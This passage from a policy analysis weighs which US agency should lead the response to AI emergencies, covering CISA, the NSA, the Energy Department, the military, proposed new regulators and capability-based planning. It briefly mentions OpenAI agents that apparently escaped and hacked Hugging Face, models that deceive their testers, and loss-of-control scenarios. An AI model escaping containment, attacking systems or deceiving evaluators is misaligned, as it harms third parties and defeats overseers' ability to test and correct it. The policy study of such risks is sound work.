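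The strongest case for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its response to the SolarWinds hack. On December 13, 2020, news broke that Russian hackers had hidden code in SolarWinds Orion, network-management software used by thousands of organizations. That night CISA ordered every civilian federal agency using Orion to disconnect it and report back by noon the next day. CISA could presumably order agencies to disconnect an AI model in the same way, and few other bodies in Washington can issue a binding order to the rest of the civilian government that fast.

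CISA has much less power over companies. A 2022 law requires infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty begins only when CISA finishes the implementing rule. CISA was still working on the rule in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

### The proposal for an AI sector

CISA would have a stronger claim to lead if AI became the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov proposed this in *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. The sector would include AI developers and their model weights, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. They argue that because many services rely on a handful of models, one compromised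 model could spread its flaws to everything built on it, and that no single company can defend against this alone. They also point out that Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

The president could make the change with a memorandum. The sector would then have its own lead agency to set security standards with the companies and coordinate the use of emergency supply laws. The 72-hour reporting law would cover AI companies, and intelligence agencies would share information about threats. Kelly and Maksimov also want Congress to have CISA audit the physical, digital and staff security of AI data centers. Their paper asks for an "AI-specific" lead agency without naming one, but Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its eight existing sectors and its experience working across departments. No federal agency is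 currently responsible for leading a national response to an attack on data centers, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Two former officials quoted in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* had doubts. Matt Hayden, a former infrastructure security official at the Department of Homeland Security, expected a turf war over who would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger parts in AI policy under Trump. Supporters of a space sector had also struggled because every department had to agree on one owner. Bob Kolasky, the former head of CISA's risk management center, thought CISA was well placed to lead but warned that the 16 existing sectors were "all over the place" in how well they worked.

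Kelly and Maksimov reasonably distinguish AI from space. When the Biden administration revised the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024, it left out space systems partly because other sectors already covered them and regulators already oversaw much of the field. No agency has comparable authority over AI. OpenAI may also be able to join the information technology sector without a presidential decision. Hayden explained that CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a program that began in July 2026.

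The larger problem is that a sector designation treats AI companies as potential victims. That fits a developer whose model has just been stolen, but a developer whose model has become dangerous on its own is the source of the emergency. The reporting law also wouldn't cover an alarming test result, because it is not a cyberattack. The designation would still be useful because it would give CISA a working relationship with the companies before anything went wrong, but it would help little in two of the four kinds of emergency.

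### CISA's lost staff

Cybersecurity Dive reported in January 2026 that CISA had shrunk from about 3,400 staff to 2,400 in the first year of the second Trump administration, as at least 998 employees quit, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere. The administration also closed offices that managed partnerships with states, businesses and allies, and ended a framework for working with industry. These changes weakened CISA's links to infrastructure operators, which were the best reason to choose it.

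The damage to CISA showed during the debate over Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally help policymakers understand such a threat but lacked "the bench strength" to take part, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). That month Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts and urged the government to empower the agency to work with AI laboratories on the worst flaws.

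CISA's leaders have changed their position on whether the agency has enough staff. In January the acting director at the time told Congress that "we have the staff that we need". By September his successor, Nick Andersen, had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had promised to refill about 600 jobs and said it might take a year or more.

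Even 600 hires would replace fewer than two-thirds of the people who left. While the department recruits, the administration's budget request for 2027 would abolish roughly 870 CISA positions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026), though some of those may already be empty. Experienced people may also be reluctant to return after seeing the administration push out their colleagues and publicly criticize their work. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *As America's Infrastructure Faces Cyber Threats* includes a request that GAO examine whether CISA can still do its job.

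Defenders of CISA can fairly reply that refilling posts is faster than building a new operations center, and that the agency's legal powers survived the cuts. But CISA would probably not keep the lead in a crisis. It has no seat on the White House task force, and it is a junior partner even in cybersecurity. The June order gave the clearinghouse for software flaws to the Treasury, but within months, without any emergency, the lead had moved to the White House. According to CDO Magazine, the White House was leading the clearinghouse when it appeared under the name Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as partners.

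### The National Security Agency

The NSA has the best technical staff of any candidate. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. In the Axios column *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skill and the people to test top models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That slightly overstates the case, since the Energy Department's laboratories also have scientists who can test models on classified computers. But those laboratories do not break foreign codes or spy on foreign networks, and if an American model were stolen, the NSA might be the first to notice it running on a rival's computers.

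Since 2022 the NSA's director has also been able to issue binding orders to operators of the government's classified and military networks, much as CISA can to civilian ones. The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on testing and is part of a unit set up to work with companies. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference near Washington, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

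By VandeHei's account, the NSA was already acting as something like a lead agency in the second half of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, which was one reason for the request to pause it. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The NSA published a warning about encryption in early December, sooner than the companies had expected, and then issued instructions for replacing vulnerable systems. All three companies welcomed them.

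VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The column does not identify its sources or explain what happens when a company refuses. The June order rules out licensing, so the government must be relying on pressure, on export controls like those it used in June, or on something it has not published. If the account is right, the NSA comes closer than any other agency to controlling what AI companies release, with no public rule that a company could challenge in court.

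### A spy agency in charge of civilian companies

The usual objection to the NSA is that an intelligence service should not direct private firms at home. Many Americans know the agency mainly from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, which showed that it had collected the records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the program in that form two years later. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others want a civilian agency to do the testing instead.

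Secrecy might prevent the engineers best able to fix a model from learning exactly what it had done wrong. The NSA's test of cyber abilities is classified, and under the order (Federal Register, 2026), the agencies share the test's results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Many researchers at AI companies are foreign citizens who cannot easily get a security clearance.

The agency's two missions also conflict, as EternalBlue shows. The NSA built this hacking tool around a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly kept the flaw secret for years. It told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers around the world, disrupting at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. A lead agency that learned of a dangerous new AI ability would face the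 same temptation to keep it for its own use.

Supporters of the NSA have two good replies. First, civilian testing has not been open either. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent, signed its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI without providing for public transparency. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Second, Britain shows that a spy agency can work openly with the public. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The centre led the technical response to WannaCry, and its officials give interviews and publish plain advice to businesses. This shows that the public will listen to a spy agency, but the centre mostly advises companies, so its record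 doesn't show that they would accept its orders.

The encryption warning fits the British pattern fairly well, apart from the months of silence before it. An early announcement might have shown attackers where to look, but it would also have given banks and hospitals a head start on replacing their encryption, which is slow and expensive. An agency that collects secrets will tend to give more weight to the risk of helping attackers, which is a reason to let someone else decide when to tell the public.

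The NSA is not safe from politics either. Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without a public explanation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called that year's removals a politically motivated purge, but noted that the NSA had escaped the deep staff cuts that hit CISA. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence has also been leading domestic discussions on technology and the economy since October. Intelligence work is already barely separate from domestic AI policy, and giving the NSA the lead would remove most of the separation that remains.

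### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department is a less obvious choice, but it is equipped for the hardest tests. It owns 17 national laboratories, which contractors run. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons and have classified computing facilities and experts on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to Horizon, the department's supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

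There is hardly any alternative to the Energy Department for testing whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The testers need to know how to build one themselves, and the law treats that knowledge as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for this risk since 2024. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, with about 96% accuracy in early trials.

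In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested the Energy Department as one home for testing whether AI models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The June 2026 order on AI security assigned the department no tasks, but that month's national security memorandum told its secretary to commission high-security computing centers and a "test range" for AI. Horizon considers the department's laboratories a plausible home for some of CAISI's work if CAISI shrinks, but treats the outcome as open.

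In September 2025, two senators, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed going much further with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have given the energy secretary 90 days to set up a testing program for the most advanced models, defined by the computing power used to train them. Developers would have had to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A company that released a covered model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would also have prepared contingency plans for loss of control, and within a year the secretary would have sent Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with nationalization among the options to consider.

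The bill, which Congress has not passed, would give Energy the power over AI companies that every other candidate lacks and end the dependence on voluntary access that weakens CAISI. Its threshold would become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power. It also deals mainly with what happens before a release, and a company can run a dangerous model on its own machines for months before releasing it.

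### Whether laboratory expertise transfers

The department's other asset is the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). The government created it in 1974 after an extortionist threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston and officials found they had no good way to search for one. Many of its members are laboratory scientists who go on call for emergencies alongside their regular jobs. They can identify a radioactive source, advise on disarming a device and predict where fallout will travel. They have also worked abroad, after a Soviet satellite carrying a reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978 and after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

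An AI version of NEST, with a roster of cleared experts who keep their regular jobs, a duty phone and frequent drills, would cost far less than a new agency and would partly solve CAISI's shortage of people to lend. But NEST works because radiation obeys known physics and instruments can detect it, and no instrument shows whether a model is deceiving its testers. NEST also supports other agencies, such as the FBI, which leads the response to a nuclear terrorist threat. It is therefore more a precedent for lending experts to a lead agency than for making the Energy Department the lead.

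The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill was a better test of whether the laboratories can help with an unfamiliar emergency at a private company. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a physicist, took scientists from the three weapons laboratories to BP's offices in Houston. They had never worked on a deepwater well, and the presidential commission on the spill found that they contributed little to BP's decisions in the first weeks. But they learned quickly, and by the time BP closed the well in July, they were questioning its engineers closely and approving the important steps.

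The laboratories would start further ahead with AI than they did with oil wells, because they have machine-learning researchers and have worked with frontier models since 2024. They also have a good record of research on software sabotage. In a 2007 test at the Idaho laboratory, researchers destroyed a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. But the laboratories would know less about a particular company's systems, and they might not have the weeks that Chu's team needed to learn. So their expertise would probably transfer quickly enough only if their staff had spent time inside the companies before the emergency.

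The department also has an interest in AI succeeding, because it runs the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to apply AI to science. A similar conflict arose at the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that it favored promotion, and in 1974 Congress split it in two. Supporters could reply that every candidate in this group uses AI heavily and that Energy at least has no spying mission. The department has one useful emergency power, which lets its secretary order power companies to act when the grid is in danger. Nobody has tested whether that power extends to cutting off a data center.

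### The Defense Department

The Defense Department has more money than the other candidates combined, along with aircraft, engineers, secure communications and officers who plan large operations. It also controls Cyber Command, the military's force for fighting on computer networks, which has about 6,000 people in its operational teams. Cyber Command can act against computers in other countries. In autumn 2020 it reportedly disrupted Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. If a stolen or runaway model were operating from servers abroad and the host government would not help, Cyber Command might be the only American body with the means and the authority to shut it down.

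The military's role at home is much narrower. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has made an exception, so they could not ordinarily seize a data center or search an AI company's offices. Military doctrine also assumes that the armed forces support a civilian agency in a domestic emergency. The act does not stop the military from supplying equipment, advice or transport, however, and governors can call on the National Guard for work that federal troops may not do. In July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent the Guard's cyber specialists to help the city of St. Paul recover from a cyberattack.

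A bigger worry is that the military depends on the technology it would be policing. American forces have used AI to find targets in the war against Iran. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to adopt AI fast and treated delay as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned models, which do not reliably do what their makers intend. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the memorandum as evidence of the military's deep reliance on AI. An official who had just given that instruction would be poorly placed to switch off a model in the middle of a war.

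### Operation Warp Speed

The best evidence for a military role comes from Operation Warp Speed, the program that developed and delivered COVID-19 vaccines. The administration announced it on May 15, 2020, two months after FEMA had taken over the wider response. HHS and the Defense Department ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna, head of the Army's supply command, was chief operating officer. They reported to the secretaries of the two departments, Alex Azar and Mark Esper.

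The military supplied mostly administrative skill. Army contracting officers negotiated billions of dollars in purchases, largely with HHS's money, under flexible rules that let them avoid much of the usual paperwork. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw work to expand vaccine plants. GAO found that the Defense Department had lent 16 people to do quality control at two plants until the manufacturers could hire their own. Officers planned deliveries to the 64 state, city and territorial health programs that would give the injections. Commercial shippers such as FedEx and UPS, not soldiers, delivered the vaccines.

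The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, and the government had shipped 300 million doses by about the end of April 2021. Domestic Preparedness describes the result as cutting vaccine production from ten years to ten months. The effort deserves only part of the credit, because scientists had worked on the underlying technology for decades. Pfizer, which produced the first authorized vaccine, took a large advance order but no federal money for its research.

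The program did worse at getting people vaccinated. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. Perna apologized to governors that month for promising them more doses than were ready to ship. Tiberius, a new system for tracking supplies, took so long to learn that it burdened already overwhelmed health workers. States had received only a few hundred million dollars to prepare. Military planners could get the vials to hospitals, but the rest depended on local health departments that neither partner controlled.

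Joint leadership often ends in quarrels, but at Operation Warp Speed it mostly held. HHS and the Defense Department shared a single goal, with a number and a date, so they could not argue for long about what success meant. Their leaders' skills barely overlapped. Slaoui did not want to run warehouses, and Perna did not claim to know which vaccines would work. There was plenty of money, which removed the usual fight over who would pay. The president badly wanted a vaccine and largely left the program alone, and the decision on safety stayed with the FDA, outside the program. The Defense Department handed the program's successor over to HHS by the end of 2021. HHS had lost the lead for the wider response, but it kept a share of this part because it brought something the Defense Department needed.

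Few of these conditions would hold on the first day of an AI emergency. Officials might disagree about the aim, with one wanting to shut a model down and another wanting to study it. The companies might resist too. Warp Speed paid manufacturers to do something they already wanted to do, and it never had to force one to stop. It also had seven months before the first vaccine was ready.

Warp Speed is a much closer match for the long work after an alarm. Replacing vulnerable encryption in thousands of banks, hospitals and power plants would be a purchasing and logistics campaign with a clear goal and companies eager for the contracts. A civilian agency that understood the problem could lead it jointly with the Defense Department, and the vaccine program suggests this would work.

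### The emergencies that each agency suits

Of the four agencies, the NSA is the best equipped to respond if a foreign state steals a model. It could trace the thief and judge what the thief could do with the weights. CISA would be better at warning other developers and helping the victim fix the security flaw, a role close to the one Homeland Security already has under the 2016 cyber directive. If the thief were an employee or a domestic criminal gang, the NSA's advantage would mostly disappear and the FBI would matter more than the NSA or CISA.

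CISA is also suited to lead when many people are using a model for hacking, because the response consists of patching software and warning infrastructure operators. It could start immediately, though with limited capacity. When people are using a model to make weapons, the Energy Department's laboratories should judge whether the technique works. The laboratories cannot find the people using it, so they would advise whoever led the search.

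If an AI model's abilities jump suddenly, the choice of lead agency depends on which ability improved. The NSA is the natural choice to evaluate a model that can break codes or attack networks, as the national laboratories are for one that can design a weapon. Neither has an obvious advantage over CAISI in evaluating a model that deceives its developers or speeds up AI research, although the NSA has far more staff to assign.

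None of these agencies is well suited to handling a loss of control on its own. CISA knows the people who run the networks, the energy secretary can give orders to power companies, and Cyber Command can reach servers abroad. Containing a model that was spreading between countries might require all three within the same hour, and no cabinet secretary is in charge of more than one of these agencies.

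## The case for a new agency

Congress could give a new agency powers that existing agencies hold separately or not at all. CAISI can evaluate a model but cannot stop one, CISA can issue urgent orders only within government, and the NSA has the experts but is a spy agency. Supporters argue that a statute could combine expertise, authority over companies and some independence from politics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

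The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents strengthened the case for a new agency. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that METR investigated the incident only because OpenAI invited it to. An agency with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation. Johnson (2026) also reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that nondisclosure agreements restrict what outside testers can discuss.

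### The designs on offer

The most ambitious design is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, to enforce a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Developers of other advanced models would submit plans before starting work and need approval before release. The new secretary would also decide what counts as "advanced" and have complete access to companies' data centers and computer systems, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

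Three other bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three sponsors from each party introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it. The others are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

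| | Where the body would sit | Routine powers | Stopping a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet department | Reviews plans, approves releases, inspects companies | The department supervises removal of dangerous abilities and destruction of any superintelligence |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce, under a new Under Secretary | Writes rules, licenses private verifiers, receives incident reports | The commerce secretary issues emergency orders |
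| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce | Places government testers inside companies, sets safety standards | The commerce secretary issues emergency orders and can block releases |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Licenses models before release, relying on private verifiers | The government can block dangerous models |

As their sponsors and reviewers describe them, these bodies would license, test and sometimes halt AI models, but none would be a lead agency as federal emergency plans use the term. They could not order the Energy Department to cut power to a data center or Cyber Command to act against a server abroad, so the president would still have to name someone to run the wider response.

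The bills also do less to unite expertise with authority than their supporters suggest. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the experts would work for the new Under Secretary, but the commerce secretary would hold the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. If a private verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, which is a long time if a model is already spreading.

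One clause of that text would make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only lawful way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. That would settle part of the argument over who is in charge, and companies would know whose order to obey. But if the secretary was slow, unreachable or too friendly with the industry, no other official could step in under another law.

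Most of the designs are weakest on independence. The president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time. The Under Secretary in the July text would not even need Senate confirmation, unlike the Commerce Department's other under secretaries. Aipolis' little-known paper *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* proposes a seven-member commission with fourteen-year terms and its own source of funds, much like the Federal Reserve's board.

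A statute makes an agency harder to abolish, but a president who dislikes its work can still fire its leaders or leave it idle. Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, before their terms ended. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on annual spending bills. In February 2025 its acting director told the staff to stop most of their work and declined to draw the next installment of that money.

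### Three bodies built for the pandemic

Britain and the United States both created new bodies because of COVID-19, and the results varied widely.

The British government announced its Vaccine Taskforce on April 17, 2020, a month after the country's first lockdown measures. The taskforce was part of the business department, and its chair, Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines, reported directly to Prime Minister Boris Johnson. A small panel of ministers could approve its deals quickly. Bingham's team chose several types of vaccine because nobody knew which would work. By December 8, when the National Health Service gave its first injection outside clinical trials, the government had contracts for 267 million doses of five vaccines. The National Audit Office, the government's auditor, put their expected cost at £2.9 billion and estimated that buying, making and delivering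 vaccines might cost up to £11.7 billion in all.

Test and Trace, the English service for finding infected people and their contacts, began on May 28, 2020, three weeks after the government named Dido Harding, a former telecoms chief executive, to run it. Its budget reached £37 billion over two years, although it spent far less. Laboratory testing capacity grew roughly fivefold between May and October, but demand exceeded it in September, as schools reopened. By early November the service had reached about two-thirds of the close contacts that infected people named, short of the 80% that the government's scientific advisers thought necessary.

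Much of the money paid for capacity that did not match demand. In June 2020 the service's call handlers were busy for about 1% of their paid time. In early 2021 it still employed around 2,500 consultants, at an average of roughly £1,100 a day each. That October the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that Test and Trace had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission and helping people return to normal life. By then the government had merged the service into a new health security agency.

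The American example is the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in December 2022. An archived White House page lists its tasks as advising the president, coordinating agencies and promoting expertise inside the government. Goodman reported for CNN that the office had about 20 staff before Trump returned to office in January 2025 and one soon afterward. By the end of June everyone had left, according to Think Global Health, although the law still required the White House to maintain the office.

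The office has since reopened. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that in July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, on loan from HHS, in charge as its only official. A second specialist worked on outbreaks at the NSC. The appointments came during an Ebola epidemic in Congo that was on course to become the largest on record. The previous staff had written a playbook for outbreaks and passed it to the NSC, but former officials could not tell NOTUS how closely anyone was following it.

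### What separated the vaccine team from the others

Money and a leader with direct access to the prime minister don't explain why the Vaccine Taskforce did better than Test and Trace, because Harding also reported to the prime minister and had a much larger budget. The pandemic office had neither advantage once a president who did not want it took over. Both seem necessary for a new body to work, but not sufficient.

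The clearest difference was that Harding's job was broader. Bingham's team mainly had to choose vaccines and sign contracts for them. Harding had to build laboratories, deliver tests, run call centers and persuade people to stay at home, and a failure at any stage wasted the work before it. People who could not afford to miss work had little reason to answer a contact tracer's call, however much testing capacity there was.

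The taskforce also relied more on existing institutions than Test and Trace did. Oxford University had been developing vaccines against related viruses for years, Britain had an experienced medicines regulator, and the health service vaccinated millions of people against flu every winter. The taskforce supplied the commercial skill these institutions lacked. Test and Trace began with national call centers run by private contractors and gave a smaller role to local public health teams, which had traced contacts for decades. From August it relied more on local councils, which could send someone to people's homes.

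The comparison is imperfect. The taskforce was fortunate that several vaccines worked. The companies also wanted to sell their vaccines, as they did under Operation Warp Speed, whereas an AI agency might have to stop a company.

Still, the record supports putting a small emergency team inside any new agency to check alarms and advise on whether to halt a model. Its first staff could come from CAISI and the national laboratories, which already have some of the needed skills. A Department of AI that had to write rules, approve models, inspect companies and negotiate a worldwide ban at the same time would start out more like Test and Trace. Hashim and colleagues describe CAISI as holding several of the SAFE draft's powers, including one to limit how fast a model's abilities grow, so the SAFE draft seems to build most on what already exists.

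The July text of the FRONTIER Act created its new office through a single line in the definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The text did not mention CAISI, authorize a budget or relax the hiring rules. An earlier version would have put CAISI into law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The essay predicted that the change would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office".

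### How long a new agency would take

A new body can open within weeks, but it takes much longer to become competent. The Vaccine Taskforce was signing contracts within about three months, but its job was narrow and a health emergency pushed ministers to act quickly. The pandemic office is a closer match for a body that Congress creates in ordinary times. The law creating it passed in late December 2022, and its first director, Paul Friedrichs, took up the post more than seven months later, on August 7, 2023 (AABB, 2023). The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, and that deadline would pass before anyone held the job if the appointment took as long as Friedrichs's did.

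Regulators take even longer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened exactly a year after its law passed and waited another two years for a Senate-confirmed director. CISA has spent more than four years on its cyberattack-reporting rule. The best comparison for technical testing is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which began as a taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and published its first test results in May 2024. It could hire quickly and did not have to write any rules.

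The pay gap that hampers CAISI would also slow a new agency's hiring. The main federal pay scale stops at $195,200, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, and recruits would have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Congress could exempt the new agency from the pay limits, as the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have done.

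Even with excellent staff, a new agency would need testing methods that do not yet exist, as Khan noted of OpenAI's blueprint. Legislators also cannot ensure that those methods will be developed by a set date.

A reasonable guess is that a new agency would need about a year before it could check a company's alarm for itself, and two or more before it had binding rules and had practiced with the companies. Hashim and colleagues think delay is the SAFE draft's biggest weakness, because most of it would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028.

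Passing a law could itself take years. The current Congress ends on January 3, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and can veto what it passes. Sanders and Casar's bill already faced long odds, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Forkast reported that in September the administration persuaded the G20 countries to endorse principles that advise against creating regulatory bodies just for AI.

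Many people who want a stronger government role would therefore rather expand existing agencies. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House to give CAISI more staff and a wider mandate, and to make the Energy Department and its laboratories federal testing sites. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, also wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and fund it properly. Either step would be quicker than creating a new agency, although a larger CAISI would still be a testing body without powers of command.

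### Covering the gap

Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until their new agency was running and had set its rules. The pause would deal directly with a sudden jump in ability, because American companies could not lawfully train the next model in the meantime. It would do nothing about the theft or misuse of existing models, and it would not bind developers abroad. Every delay in hiring would also cost the industry money, so companies would press for quick rules even if they were worse.

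The SAFE draft would give the commerce secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, while the rest of the system was still being built. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill from July would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Both proposals are sensible because a cabinet department already has lawyers, duty officers and a route to the president. But in the first months the secretary would depend on the few testers CAISI has now.

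Hashim and colleagues report that, as a stopgap, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire private safety auditors by December 31. If an alarm came in 2027, those auditors might be the only people outside the company who had already examined the model. A law creating a new agency could require the auditors to answer the government's questions from the day the law passed, and could name an official to ask those questions until the agency had a director.

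## The case for a different lead for each kind of emergency

A government that cannot wait for a new agency could divide the job among its existing agencies, since each suits a different kind of emergency. On this view, the term "AI emergency" covers too many kinds of emergency for one agency to lead the response to all of them. Similarly, a refinery fire and an insulin shortage both involve chemistry, but governments do not put a single chemistry agency in charge of both.

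### Planning without forecasts

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent argument for naming several leads in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a planning paper from August 2026. They object to the way governments usually plan, which is to rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country then faced a virus that people without symptoms could spread, which its plans had not anticipated. AI is even harder to forecast. Britain's national assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

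Their alternative, which comes from defense planning, is to work out what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, without guessing which is most likely. They chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they picked three either-or features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, which gives up to eight per class. For cyberattacks the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many actors had the ability, and whether a human approved the AI's actions. They wanted to avoid a lopsided set like the one behind an older US list of emergency capabilities, in which 12 of 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

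They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether the crisis calls for it, whether a competent government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate, on three-point scales, how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. A government can filter the results by any rule it chooses, such as keeping only the capabilities that help without backfiring.

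The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative because they did the rating themselves and no capability received more than two ratings. Twelve of the 13 would generally need preparation in advance. The gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do part of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at the same time, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail.

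Coordination did well under almost every rule. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries were worth preparing whatever the crisis, and a government could start on both before agreeing how to weigh the risks. The exception was a rule that counted only actions that decide the outcome. Mobilizing institutions decided it in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment.

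Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments decide beforehand which institution, and where possible which office, will lead in each class of crisis. They also recommend checking which working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators already exist. Both steps take few resources. Mengesha and colleagues cite a finding by Chatham House, a British think tank, that such networks formed during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19, but would have been more useful if they had existed beforehand.

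This advice goes further than the results support. If coordination helps in every class, that justifies having a lead, but not a different one for each of the four classes. The pilot also found that scenarios within one class differed from each other about as much as scenarios from different classes, which weakens the case for sorting by class. The choice of classes is debatable too, since there is no separate one for a stolen model or for a sudden jump in ability that has not yet hurt anybody. The pilot collected too few ratings to settle much, and the experience of governments that already divide the lead is better evidence.

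### Britain's list of lead departments

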